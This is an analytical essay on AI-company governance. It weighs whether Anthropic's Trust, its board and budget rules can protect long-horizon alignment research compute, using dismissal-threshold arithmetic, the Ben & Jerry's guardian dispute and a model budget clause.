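Amodei also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering aggressively for biological risks, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly but suspects that other considerations forced some of them. The list suggests that chief executives have some freedom and that replacing one could matter. But none of the choices in Mowshowitz's summary concerns how Anthropic divides its research compute.

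### The dismissal threshold

A simple formula brings these difficulties together. A board that cares only about the mission should dismiss its chief executive only if

b × q × L > C.

Here b is the board's confidence that executives are withholding resources from the research, and q is the chance that a successor would restore them. L is the loss to the mission if the resources are not restored, and C is the harm caused by the dismissal itself. The dismissal causes C in every case, but it prevents L only if the executives are in fact withholding resources and the successor restores them.

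Suppose the company could contribute at most 100 points to its mission, and that a dismissal would lose 5 of them through resignations, delays and cancelled contracts. If b is 0.5 and q is 0.4, the expected benefit of a dismissal is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the loss, so the board should act only if the loss exceeds 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 points. Executives could therefore waste almost a quarter of the company's value to the mission, and sensible directors who cared only about the mission would still keep them.

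With less confidence, say b and q both at 0.2, the threshold is 5 ÷ 0.04 = 125 points, which is more than the company could contribute in total. Such a board would never dismiss anyone over research, whatever its legal powers.

Waiting for better evidence reduces the loss that dismissal can prevent, because a successor can't undo losses that have already happened. Suppose that starving the research of resources will cause a loss of 40 points over five years, spread evenly. At the start the directors have a 20% suspicion, so the expected benefit of dismissal is 0.2 × 0.4 × 40 = 3.2 points. This is less than the 5 points that dismissal would lose, so they wait. Halfway through, their confidence has risen to 50%, but only 20 points of the loss are still preventable, so the expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 4 points, which is still too low. After five years they may be certain, but no loss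 is left to prevent. Dismissal was not worthwhile at any of these three moments, even though the total loss was well above 25 points.

This matters most for long-horizon alignment research. A company can often catch up later on a product it neglected, but alignment results may be worth much less if they arrive after the company has built the kind of system they apply to and put it into use.

The formula treats a dismissal as a decision about a single complaint, but a board would usually have several. A chief executive who starves alignment research may also be neglecting security or misleading the directors about other things, and the combined loss could pass the threshold even if the loss from the research alone didn't.

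### Starving a team without breaking a rule

A low value of b is easy to understand because there are many ways to weaken a team. An executive can do any of the following without breaking a typical company rule or intending harm.

- **Delay:** Research leaders approve an experiment but put it behind a training run, then behind the next one. The team gets its chips eight months late, by which time the model it wanted to study is out of date.
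- **Unfilled posts:** The budget gives the team twenty positions, but recruiters are busy with other teams and nobody replaces the people who leave. On paper the team is as large as ever.
- **Reassignment:** The company asks alignment researchers to help test a new model for a few weeks. They are good at it, so the company asks again for the following release.
- **Relabelling:** Managers count work on current products, such as training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, as alignment research. The reported safety share can then rise while long-horizon work shrinks.
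- **Loss of model access:** The team keeps its chips but has to work with last year's model, perhaps because the company has restricted the newest one for security reasons. Researchers can still publish papers, so the loss is easy to overlook.

Several of these can happen at once, and their effects multiply. If a team has filled 80% of its posts and its members spend 80% of their time on their own research, it has 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the research time in its budget, even if it has kept all its chips.

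A board that looked only at the compute budget would miss most of this. Unfilled posts, reassignment and lost model access don't change the number of chips, and relabelling can make that number look better. Directors would notice delay only if someone compared what the team received, and when, with what it was budgeted. They would also have to know what kind of research the team did with its chips, which is much harder to put in a quarterly report.

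### What would make dismissal more credible

The threshold depends on a few quantities that a board or guardian could try to change. The table starts from the same case as before and changes these quantities one at a time, then together. The last column shows the threshold, which is the loss above which the board should act.

| Case | b | q | C | Threshold for L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 25 |
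| Better information | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5 | about 14 |
| A ready successor | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Staff support | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| All of these | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | about 3 |

Better information raises b only when executives are giving the research too few resources. At other times it would reassure the board, which is also useful because it prevents a serious mistake. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, want corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. That could help if the committee's members talk to researchers directly. A guardian could go further and employ its own researcher to follow the alignment teams' work, so that the company couldn't fire that researcher for reporting bad news.

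Finding a successor who would restore the research may be harder. The obvious candidates are senior executives, who probably helped draw up the budgets in question. An outsider might care more about alignment but would need months to learn how the company works, and its best researchers might leave before then. A board can reduce the problem by getting to know possible successors and asking them what they would do about research, well before it has any complaint against the current chief executive.

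Staff support makes a large difference in the table and is connected to the other quantities. If respected researchers had already complained that they couldn't do their work, the directors would have better evidence and face fewer resignations after firing the chief executive. But a dismissal that lowers the value of the company's shares costs employees money even when they agree with the reason for it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that OpenAI's nonprofit board may have misjudged the reaction partly because it was far removed from the employees' daily experience. Directors don't need much scientific knowledge to learn how staff see the company, so this may be the easiest of the weaknesses to correct.

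The critics' case is less convincing where it treats dismissal as the only penalty. A board can also reduce a bonus or replace a less senior executive. Suppose that reducing a bonus sets the mission back 0.1 points and has only a 10% chance of changing the budget. With b at 0.5, the board should do it for any loss above 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 2 points. Such penalties are weak, but they do little enough harm to the mission that a board can use them against fairly small cuts.

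### Whether an unused threat can work

A chief executive who fears dismissal may protect alignment research without the board having to act. Stein-Perlman applies similar reasoning to the trustees, arguing that stockholders' power over the Trust could restrain them even if nobody used it. If that is right, the Trust's power over directors could restrain executives too, and the fact that the Trust has never removed a chief executive is little evidence of how strong that power is.

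Investors' behaviour is mixed evidence of how seriously they take guardians. Fried and Reiter think that the risk of installing guardians can explain why Anthropic adopted its kill switch, which would have little purpose if the guardians were harmless. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post drew the opposite conclusion, doubting that Google and Amazon would have invested billions in a company that might make their investment worthless by pausing its work. Others replied that investors may consider a pause unlikely, or accept some risk of losing everything for a high expected return. Investors could fund a company with a strong Trust if they expected the Trust to be cautious, so the investments don't settle the question.

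Deterrence still depends on the threshold. A chief executive who knows that the board will tolerate a loss of 25 points has little to fear from causing a loss of 20. Uncertainty helps the board, because an executive who can't tell whether the limit is 10 or 25 is safest staying below 10. But even then, the threat of firing doesn't protect the first 10 points, which may be most of what an alignment team has.

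The threat of firing also deters an executive only if he or she expects the board to find out. Stockholders would learn within hours if the Trust's directors fired Amodei, so the stockholders' threat against the trustees is serious. The board's threat against executives is also strong when the act is conspicuous, such as closing an alignment team or openly breaking a published promise to provide compute. It is much weaker when a team's experiments start eight months late and four of its twenty posts stay empty.

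## The view that choosing directors shapes research budgets indirectly

A board will rarely catch an executive who lets a team's experiments fall behind schedule or its positions stay unfilled, but a chief executive who wants the alignment team to succeed will try to prevent both. Supporters of mission locks therefore put most of their hope in choosing the right people. If a guardian picks directors who care about the mission, and those directors pick and oversee a chief executive who also cares about it, the guardian may never need to review a budget.

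### The designers' case

Soon after Anthropic announced its Trust, the lawyers who designed it explained its rationale in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). The paper starts from the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful and that laws and norms don't yet constrain the companies that build it. Anthropic therefore wanted to bind itself while still being able to make profits for investors.

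In Morley and colleagues' design, the Trust chooses most of the people who weigh the mission against profit. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues regularly reconsider them. The company chose the first trustees, but trustees pick their own successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. Morley and colleagues call the Trust "a kind of modest experiment" and don't discuss research budgets.

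Anthropic doesn't expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions, which it believes rarely involve a conflict between profit and the public benefit. It wants the Trust to matter at key moments, for example by giving leaders a reason not to put being first to market above everything else. By this standard, an alignment team's quarterly request for chips is a day-to-day decision. The Trust could affect the answer only through the people who give it, and this could happen in four ways.

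### Choosing people who share the mission

Aghion and Tirole's model gives this channel some support. A guardian that chooses well raises α, their measure of how closely the manager's aims match the board's. In the earlier example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the board's expected return from 0.505B to 0.586B, where B is the value of its favourite project.

If the board instead doubled its own chance of being informed from 10% to 20%, and the manager's chance fell from 90% to 80% in response, the board could expect only 0.52B. In this example, choosing a slightly better manager is worth about five times as much to the board as doubling its own chance of being informed.

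A guardian's priorities may weaken before they reach the manager who divides up the chips, because the Trust chooses directors, who choose a chief executive, who chooses research leaders. If each of them gives long-horizon alignment research 80% of the priority that the person above would give it, the directors give it 80% of the guardian's priority, the chief executive 64% and the research leaders about 51%. The real losses could be much smaller or larger. They are likely to be larger if nobody asks candidates specifically about this kind of research, since almost every candidate for a senior job at an AI company will say that safety matters.

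The Trust's public statements suggest that it selects directors on broader criteria. In Anthropic's announcement of Narasimhan's appointment, Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, said the Trust's role was to choose directors who would responsibly balance the company's commitment to stockholders with its mission, and praised Narasimhan for a career spent "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly". A director chosen for these reasons might strongly support alignment research, or might think that the chips should go to products for now.

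Directors chosen by Anthropic's Trust have not yet had to pick a chief executive, because Dario Amodei, a co-founder, already held the job when the Trust began. If Anthropic treats alignment research well today, the founders' own values probably explain this better than the Trust's choices do. The Trust's indirect influence over research budgets won't be properly tested until the founders leave.

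If choosing directors shapes research budgets, there should be some signs of it. Directors might tie part of the chief executive's bonus to long-horizon research, or ask candidates for the job how they would divide compute in a shortage. Safety research's share of resources might rise after a new chief executive arrives. Outsiders can see who gets appointed, but they usually can't see the rest. Foundation-owned companies in other industries offer a rough comparison, since the foundations have been choosing directors for decades.

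### Planning around what the board will accept

Executives may also change a budget because of what they expect directors to say about it. Suppose a draft compute plan gives alignment research 3% of research compute. While preparing for the board meeting, the chief executive remembers that two directors asked about this research last time and raises the figure to 4%. By Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 research compute spending, that percentage point would have been worth about $41 million. The directors would have caused the increase without voting on it, and perhaps without knowing it.

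The board's indirect influence on research budgets depends much more on ordinary embarrassment than on the threat of firing. A chief executive who would never expect to lose the job over one budget may still want to avoid an awkward discussion with the board or a worse performance review.

But this works only if executives expect the directors to see a separate figure for alignment research. If the board receives a plan with a single line for "research", executives can expect questions only about the total. They also have to believe that some director will care about the alignment figure. If directors mostly ask whether the next model is safe to release, executives will make sure the testers have enough chips, possibly by taking them from long-horizon work.

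It is very hard to tell from a board's records whether executives adjust research budgets in advance to suit the directors. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that boards rarely disagreed with managers, but this could be because managers avoided proposals the board would reject or because the board was passive. Earlier drafts of a budget would be better evidence, because they could show what executives changed before the meeting.

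A change in the board's membership would also help test this view. Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026. If executives plan around these directors' views, their compute plans since then should differ from earlier ones. Even someone with access to both sets of plans would have trouble interpreting the difference, because Anthropic's total compute and models were changing quickly at the same time.

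### Advice from people who can replace directors

Trustees can also advise the company's leaders, particularly on AI's risks and its effects on society, according to Anthropic's announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment. Executives have more reason to listen to the trustees than to an outside consultant, because the trustees can change the board that the executives report to.

The trustees can help an alignment team only if they learn that it has a problem. The 2023 design gives them advance notice of certain important board actions, but the board takes no action on a refused request for chips, so the notice wouldn't cover it.

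The trustees' right to information is more promising. Morley and colleagues describe a broad power to request whatever is reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, though the company may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. A quarterly list of what the alignment teams requested, what they received and when would reveal little about customers and cost almost nothing to produce. The trustees could probably get one by asking. Outsiders can't check whether the right still exists in this form because the trust agreement isn't public, as loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

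The best public example of informal influence is the Financial Times' report that trustees encouraged a limited rollout of Mythos, the model whose delay Amodei lists among Anthropic's costly choices. If the report is right, trustees weighed in on one of the company's biggest decisions of the year without replacing anyone. Their effect is less clear, since the executives may already have preferred a limited rollout.

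The example concerns a release, not a research budget, and trustees can influence releases much more easily. Senior leaders know that a release decision is coming, and the trustees have received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. Nobody prepares a report for them when a research leader tells an alignment team to wait another quarter.

The closest published link between a trustee and Anthropic's research is Anthropic's statement that Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, would lend insight to its economic research. Bernanke can presumably recognize good economic studies and explain to executives why they deserve support. A trustee who knew alignment research equally well could do the same for an alignment team.

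Advice usually leaves few traces that outsiders can find. There might be an email, a meeting note or a decision that changed the following week, but the public normally hears about it only if someone tells a reporter.

### Legal cover for spending on the mission

The last channel is legal permission to accept lower profits, which helps executives who already want to spend money on the mission but worry that investors will object.

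Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders if they had refused Elon Musk's 2022 offer because they thought he was the wrong person to control a public forum. His reason was that Musk had offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. The public benefit corporation form is supposed to prevent that situation.

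This protection matters most when a company is sold. It matters much less for a research budget, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary companies who pay for research that may never earn anything. They can say that alignment research will make later products more reliable or help the company avoid a disaster. The extra protection would make a difference mainly if the directors admitted that the spending would never benefit shareholders, for example because they planned to give an expensive safety method to every competitor for free.

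This channel can affect an alignment team's compute only if executives are holding back because they fear a lawsuit. That seems unlikely to be the usual problem. Executives more often refuse a team's request because they want the chips for a training run. A legal right to sacrifice profit also doesn't stop employees who own shares from leaving for a competitor if the share price falls.

Legal cover could at least leave a written record, since board minutes might give the public benefit as the reason for a decision, or a company might tell investors how much a safety measure had cost. Anthropic could have used its prospectus to warn investors to expect such costs, but Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to pay them. That could make a large sacrifice harder to defend to shareholders later, even if the sacrifice was legal.

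### Directors who don't know the research

All four channels need someone near the top who can tell whether alignment research is getting what it needs. The people in those positions at Anthropic are distinguished mostly in other fields. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the Trust is supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that the trustees in October 2026 were Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Bernanke; the national security expert Richard Fontaine; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them made a career in AI safety. The Trust once included an alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, but he left in April 2024 for a job at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, according to an update to *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit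 Trust is powerless*.

The board has a similar gap. Its safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

Suppose, for example, that an alignment team wants to train a model with a hidden goal and then test whether its methods can find that goal. A director with no background in the field can ask what the experiment costs, how long it will take and what the team would do differently depending on the result. But the experiment's value depends largely on whether a planted goal resembles one that might arise by accident, and the director would have to rely on other people to judge that. If a research leader who wants the chips for something else says the experiment is unrealistic, the director can't easily disagree.

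General experience of running research is still valuable. The head of a drug company regularly decides whether to keep funding projects that take ten years or more and usually fail. Stubbs was Harvard's dean of science for six years and the first project scientist of an observatory that took many years to begin its main survey. People with this background probably know how a long project can fail when its managers keep temporarily moving its staff to other work, and they can ask about that without understanding the science.

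This may be the more useful kind of knowledge for dividing chips each quarter. It helps much less with relabelling, because a director can spot that only by telling the two kinds of safety work apart.

A guardian could fix much of this by appointing one or two people who know the field. They would need to be independent of Anthropic, but many of the best-qualified candidates work there, used to work there or work for a competitor.

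### Whether shared values last

A director who cares about long-horizon research when appointed may also care less about it five years later, because directors come to identify with the company's success. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and any product delay now costs far more than it did when the Trust chose its first director.

Some directors will change their minds for good reasons. A director who joined the board believing in long-horizon research might be persuaded that studying today's models is the best preparation for later ones. A guardian would find it hard to tell whether good arguments or years of commercial pressure had changed the director's mind, and the director might not know either.

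Trustees can also drift from the mission, and they work closely with the people they are supposed to watch. Under the 2023 design, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee. In August 2026, the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, Kahn reported. Moves like this can bring someone who takes the mission seriously into management. They could also give other trustees who want a job there a reason to avoid conflict with the company's executives.

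The Trust can respond to drift by replacing a director, which is much less disruptive than firing a chief executive. Suppose replacing a director sets the mission back by 0.5 points and the new director has a 10% chance of restoring the research's resources. If the trustees are 50% sure that something is wrong, they should act when the loss from drift exceeds 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 10 points, compared with 25 for firing the chief executive in the earlier example. Not reappointing a director whose term is ending would do even less harm, but the trustees would still have to notice that the director had stopped asking about the research.

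## The view that mission guardians should stay out of research budgets

Trustees who found that alignment research was losing compute might want to press for a different budget instead of replacing a director. Some people think this would be a mistake because mission guardians should leave the allocation of compute to executives and research leaders, who know the work.

### Judgement, speed and the cost of mistakes

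Trustees and outside directors work part-time, and few have done AI research. Suppose a research leader picks the better of two experiments 80% of the time, a trustee does so 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 44% of choices (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), and the research leader will be right in about 73% of those disagreements (0.32 ÷ 0.44). A trustee who always overruled the leader would reduce the share of good choices from 80% to 60%.

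The example assumes that both people want the same thing. A research leader whose bonus depends on the next model may choose well between two alignment experiments but badly between alignment and product work. If the leader is right only half the time when choosing between alignment and product work, the same trustee would make better decisions by overruling the leader. So the argument from competence is strong for individual experiments but much weaker for how much alignment research receives in total.

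Guardians could also slow a company down. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, said in an interview for Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) that Anthropic's managers and investors now also need the Trust or its directors to agree, which can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Trustees couldn't keep up with Anthropic's daily compute meetings, but the company can wait a week for them to agree to a total it sets once a year.

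The last objection is that guardians lose little when they are wrong. The Trust's shares in Anthropic pay no dividends, so if a trustee insisted on a wasteful research programme, investors and employees would lose money but the trustee would not. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals". They doubt that a company can solve the problem with bonuses, because benefit to society is too open-ended a goal to reward.

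Yet trustees are useful partly because they have no financial stake. If they owned shares, they would gain from moving chips from research to products. Executives don't suffer the full consequences of their mistakes either, since most of the harm from neglected alignment research would fall on the public.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

The most detailed warning about powerful guardians comes from the case of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. Fried and Reiter looked for companies where self-appointed guardians can override investors to pursue a mission that conflicts sharply with profit, and found only three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They left out companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling charities rely on the companies' profits to pay for their work.

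Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can do too much, harming both investors and their own mission, a danger they call "Ben & Jerry's risk". Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little.

In 2000, the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont company known for its progressive politics. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to give Ben & Jerry's an independent board with eleven seats. Unilever filled two of them, and the directors in the other nine chose their own colleagues and successors. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

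For two decades Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disagreements privately. Then, in July 2021, the board decided over Unilever's objections not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel. The directors, led by their chair, Anuradha Mittal, wanted to end sales in the occupied West Bank. Fried and Reiter point out that Israeli law didn't allow Zinger to refuse to sell there while selling in Israel, so ending those sales meant leaving Israel altogether. Ben & Jerry's chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a line to the public announcement promising to stay in Israel, and the board disowned it the same day.

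The reaction hurt Unilever more than Ben & Jerry's. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and both Zinger and a group of shareholders sued. Fried and Reiter report that the fall in Unilever's share price cost stockholders almost $10 billion within a very short period. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

The board's decision probably caused only part of this. Unilever had also released disappointing results, and one of the news reports that Fried and Reiter cite attributes a 6% drop in the shares to rising commodity prices.

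In June 2022, Unilever overrode the board by selling the Israeli business to Zinger. According to Unilever's announcement, Zinger would sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names throughout Israel and the West Bank. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Zinger no longer needs a licence and can keep selling indefinitely.

That is a little too strong. In a statement quoted by World Israel News, Ben & Jerry's said it would no longer profit from sales in Israel. Fortune (2022) reported that the independent board also said people should not confuse Zinger's products with Ben & Jerry's. The directors had ended the company's financial connection to sales they objected to, but had lost any say over them.

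The board sued Unilever over the sale in July 2022, settled that December, and sued again in November 2024 over the settlement. In December 2025, Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever did this partly to escape the board. At the time of the spin-off, Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

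In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the second lawsuit. He ruled that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf over the appointment and removal of directors, but could challenge the new eligibility rules (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Days later the company named three new independent directors. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (*Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026) that the company had added them improperly. A spokesperson said the appointments were meant to give Ben & Jerry's the governance that the merger agreement requires.

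The paper discloses that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of these disputes.

### Why Fried and Reiter prefer a guardian that investors can remove

Unilever spent more than four years in conflict with directors it couldn't easily remove. Anthropic's investors can end the Trust's power if a large enough majority of them agree, and Fried and Reiter think this makes a similar disaster much less likely. They expect the trustees and their directors to avoid anything that most investors would strongly oppose. If they didn't, investors could still remove them.

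Investors might use this power just when the trustees are right, but Fried and Reiter expect them to use it mainly against trustees who are being unreasonable. They argue that a large majority of investors would probably not object to protecting humanity from a real danger, and that those who did might fear public criticism or government intervention. They also admit that the arrangement weakens the guardians and makes them more likely to do too little.

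Fried and Reiter worry mainly about the risk to companies and investors. They say they don't know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's guardians had less protection from investors. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's structure is untested, and that other companies might copy it if it works for 10 or 15 years.

The evidence for this view is thin because only two companies have had guardians that investors couldn't remove. Both went through a public crisis, Ben & Jerry's from 2021 and OpenAI in 2023, but two cases are too few to tell how often such crises happen.

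Investors are unlikely to organise a vote to remove trustees for requesting slightly more alignment research, so the trustees could press for modest amounts fairly safely. Their position would be weaker if the research was expensive and the danger was years away. Fried and Reiter assume that investors would recognise a real threat to humanity, but long-horizon research is supposed to begin before the threat is obvious.

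Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can achieve much, because competitors will take any profitable opportunity those companies give up. This is a good argument against relying on one company to withhold a dangerous product. It applies less well to alignment research, because competitors can't undo a useful result and may adopt it if the company publishes it.

### How well the case fits a research budget

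The Ben & Jerry's board made a public commercial decision about one of the most divisive conflicts in the world, so politicians and pension funds reacted. If Anthropic's trustees asked executives to raise alignment research's share of research compute from 3% to 5%, most investors would never hear about it, and no government would have a reason to intervene. The trustees could still waste compute, but that would be a much smaller mistake.

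The independent directors also had little control over ordinary spending. Fried and Reiter note that, unlike OpenAI's nonprofit directors, they "could not direct the funds and personnel" of the company. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of how guardians would handle a budget.

A closer comparison is an earlier disagreement, in 2008, when Ben & Jerry's chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that the closure would conflict with the social mission, and that Unilever agreed to keep the plant open. If that account is right, the guardians changed a decision about resources without a lawsuit or a public fight. The only source for it is the board's legal complaint, and nobody knows whether Unilever would have kept the plant open without the objection.

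Unilever's 2000 agreement with Ben & Jerry's required the company's charitable giving to continue for at least ten years and let the independent board decide how to divide it. Payments to the company's charitable arm, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, continued after that period and were about $5 million a year by 2025. Unilever then cut off the money, saying that the trustees had resisted basic oversight and not cooperated with auditors.

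The Ben & Jerry's Foundation said it would suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless it won its legal challenge (Vermont Business Magazine, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, 2026). Magnum disputes the foundation's account and says it is "firmly committed" to providing funding (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026).

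Whoever is right about the audit, the foundation was vulnerable because the company controlled the money and the ten-year guarantee had long since expired. An alignment team that depends on executives' goodwill is in a similar position. Ben & Jerry's guardians had too little power to keep their own charity funded, although Fried and Reiter present them as having too much, which may be true of the company's licences.

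### Founders and research leaders as protectors of the mission

Another reason to keep guardians out of budgets is that a company may already have people who can protect its mission better. Founders who started the company because they worried about AI usually know the research well, and employees are more likely to trust them than to trust an outside trustee. Founders can also protect a project immediately, without waiting for a report or persuading a board.

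Fried and Reiter's account of Ben & Jerry's before the sale explains why founders might spend money on a mission. Cohen and the other founder, Jerry Greenfield, controlled the company and were its largest shareholders. They had reason to support a cause that reduced profits whenever the cause was worth more to them personally than their share of the lost profits.

The same reasoning suggests that Anthropic's founders could be generous with research funding. Each appears to own slightly less than 2% of the company. If Anthropic spent $100 million on alignment research that never earned anything, each founder's share of the loss would be less than $2 million. A founder who valued the research at more than that would want Anthropic to fund it. But founders would also bear little of the cost if the research were useless, which is the complaint critics make about trustees.

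Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recently made a costly decision of this kind. He said the company would wait at least six weeks longer before training its next model so that it could first strengthen its security and safeguards (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if the company hadn't made enough progress by January. This is good evidence that a founder will sometimes put safety ahead of speed, but weaker evidence about long-horizon research, because the security and safeguards work concerns the company's next model.

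Relying on founders fails if they change their minds, as when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Fried and Reiter attribute that decision to competition, citing a Wall Street Journal report that the company would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. The founders may have had good reasons, but anyone counting on the earlier policy had no way to hold them to it. A founder who decided that long-horizon research could wait would be equally free to postpone it.

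Founders can also lose control without changing their minds. By 1999, Ben & Jerry's shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, which attracted buyers, and Unilever acquired the company the next year. Cohen still campaigns for the company's social mission, but its chief executive, Jochanan Senf, told Brady that Cohen hasn't had a formal role there for a long time and that "the management team is running the business".

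Research leaders are even less secure, because they rarely control a company's shares. A leader who protects an alignment team may leave for a competitor or lose an argument with the chief executive, and a successor may have other priorities. An outside guardian is most useful at that point, but only if it already knows what resources the team used to receive.

### Whether alignment research can pay for itself

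If alignment research makes products better, executives should want to fund it without pressure from a guardian. Customers won't pay much for a system that ignores their instructions or deletes their files, so a method that prevents this is worth money. For example, researchers interested in long-term safety helped develop ways to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, and OpenAI later used such training to make ChatGPT more helpful.

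A company that follows this reasoning will still favour research that pays off soon. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of producing $100 million in extra profit, for an expected gain of $20 million. If the company discounts future gains by 20% a year, a gain that arrives in one year is worth $20 million ÷ 1.2, or about $16.7 million today, and the project is a good investment. If the same gain arrives in five years, it is worth $20 million ÷ 1.2⁵, or about $8 million today, which is less than the project costs, so the company should refuse.

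Competitors may also copy the method. If the company then keeps only half of the gain, even the one-year project is worth only about $8.3 million to it. The copying would still help the mission, because more AI systems would behave as people intend.

Some of the most important failures might also be invisible to customers. A model could follow every instruction in ordinary use and still have a goal that would become dangerous only if it gained much more power. Customers would not complain about such a model, so finding the goal would bring in little extra revenue. A team that had to justify its budget by how much its work helped products would therefore have good reason to study the mistakes customers notice instead.

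## The view that only rules on the budget itself can protect research

An alignment team is less likely to drift towards fixing the mistakes customers notice if it doesn't have to win its budget every quarter. Some people therefore want a rule that sets the research budget in advance and that managers can't change on their own.

Under such a rule, a long project keeps its chips unless someone with the right authority agrees to a cut, whereas normally it loses them unless an executive steps in. In the earlier example, a four-year project had a 44% chance of surviving its quarterly budgets. If managers could cut it only once a year, and it still had a 95% chance of surviving each review, its chance of lasting all four years would rise to 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

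A rule also gives directors something they can check without judging the research, such as whether a team entitled to 10,000 chips received only 6,000.

### Six ways to bind a budget

Each of the instruments in the table leaves managers some room to weaken the research.

| Instrument | Who enforces it | What managers can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety share | The board or guardian | Choose the projects and stretch the definition of safety research | Some chips go to safety work when another use is worth more |
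| Ring-fenced budget | The board, which sets the condition for releasing the money or chips | Deliver chips late and leave posts unfilled | The company has less to draw on in a shortage |
| Cuts as a reserved matter | The board or guardian, by refusing consent | Present every cut as urgent, or never raise the budget | Decisions take longer |
| Research head whom the board appoints and removes | The board | Refuse the head's requests and leave the head out of meetings | The head and the chief executive may clash |
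| Money held outside the company | Trustees or grant-makers | Withhold models, data and unpublished results | Outside teams duplicate equipment and know less |
| Minimum set by regulation | A government agency or its auditors | Relabel work and lobby for looser definitions | One rule covers companies with different needs |

A minimum share protects a team better when the company's computing capacity grows, and a ring-fenced budget protects it better when capacity shrinks. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for research and reserves 10,000 of them for alignment. If the total doubles, a 10% share grows to 20,000 chips, while a ring-fenced budget of 10,000 falls to 5% of the total. If the total instead halves to 50,000 because a supply contract collapses, the 10% share falls to 5,000 chips, perhaps in the middle of a long experiment, while the ring-fenced budget stays at 10,000. A company could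 promise the team whichever is larger.

Making cuts a reserved matter protects only what a team already has. It may also make executives hesitate to give a team extra chips this year, because they couldn't easily take them back next year. The company could avoid this by letting managers lend chips temporarily without the rule covering them.

A head of alignment research who reports to the board could tell directors about late chips and unfilled posts that the chief executive would prefer to leave out. Many companies have a head of internal audit who reports to a committee of directors for the same reason. The board would also have to set the research head's pay, or the chief executive could still punish candour with a smaller bonus. The research head can't supply the missing chips, though, so this works best alongside one of the other instruments.

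Only regulation binds a company's competitors as well. A company that voluntarily reserves a tenth of its research compute may fall behind rivals that don't, and its executives will use this to argue against the rule whenever it comes up for renewal.

### A model clause

The details of a rule matter a great deal, because managers can satisfy a vague one without changing anything. A company and its guardian might agree to something like this:

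> 1. "Research compute" means all the computing capacity that the company and its affiliates own, rent or borrow, except what they use to answer customers' requests.
> 2. The company shall give eligible work at least 10% of research compute over each calendar year and at least 7% in each quarter.
> 3. Eligible work is research whose main purpose is to make AI systems that are more capable than the company's current ones act as people intend. Testing or training a model for release, monitoring models in use and securing the company's systems do not count.
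> 4. The company shall weight each chip by how much computation it can do. It shall supply at least half of the minimum on the kind of cluster that trains its newest model.
> 5. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the head of alignment research shall tell the board and the guardian what the teams requested, what they received and when. An auditor chosen by the guardian shall check the figures every year.
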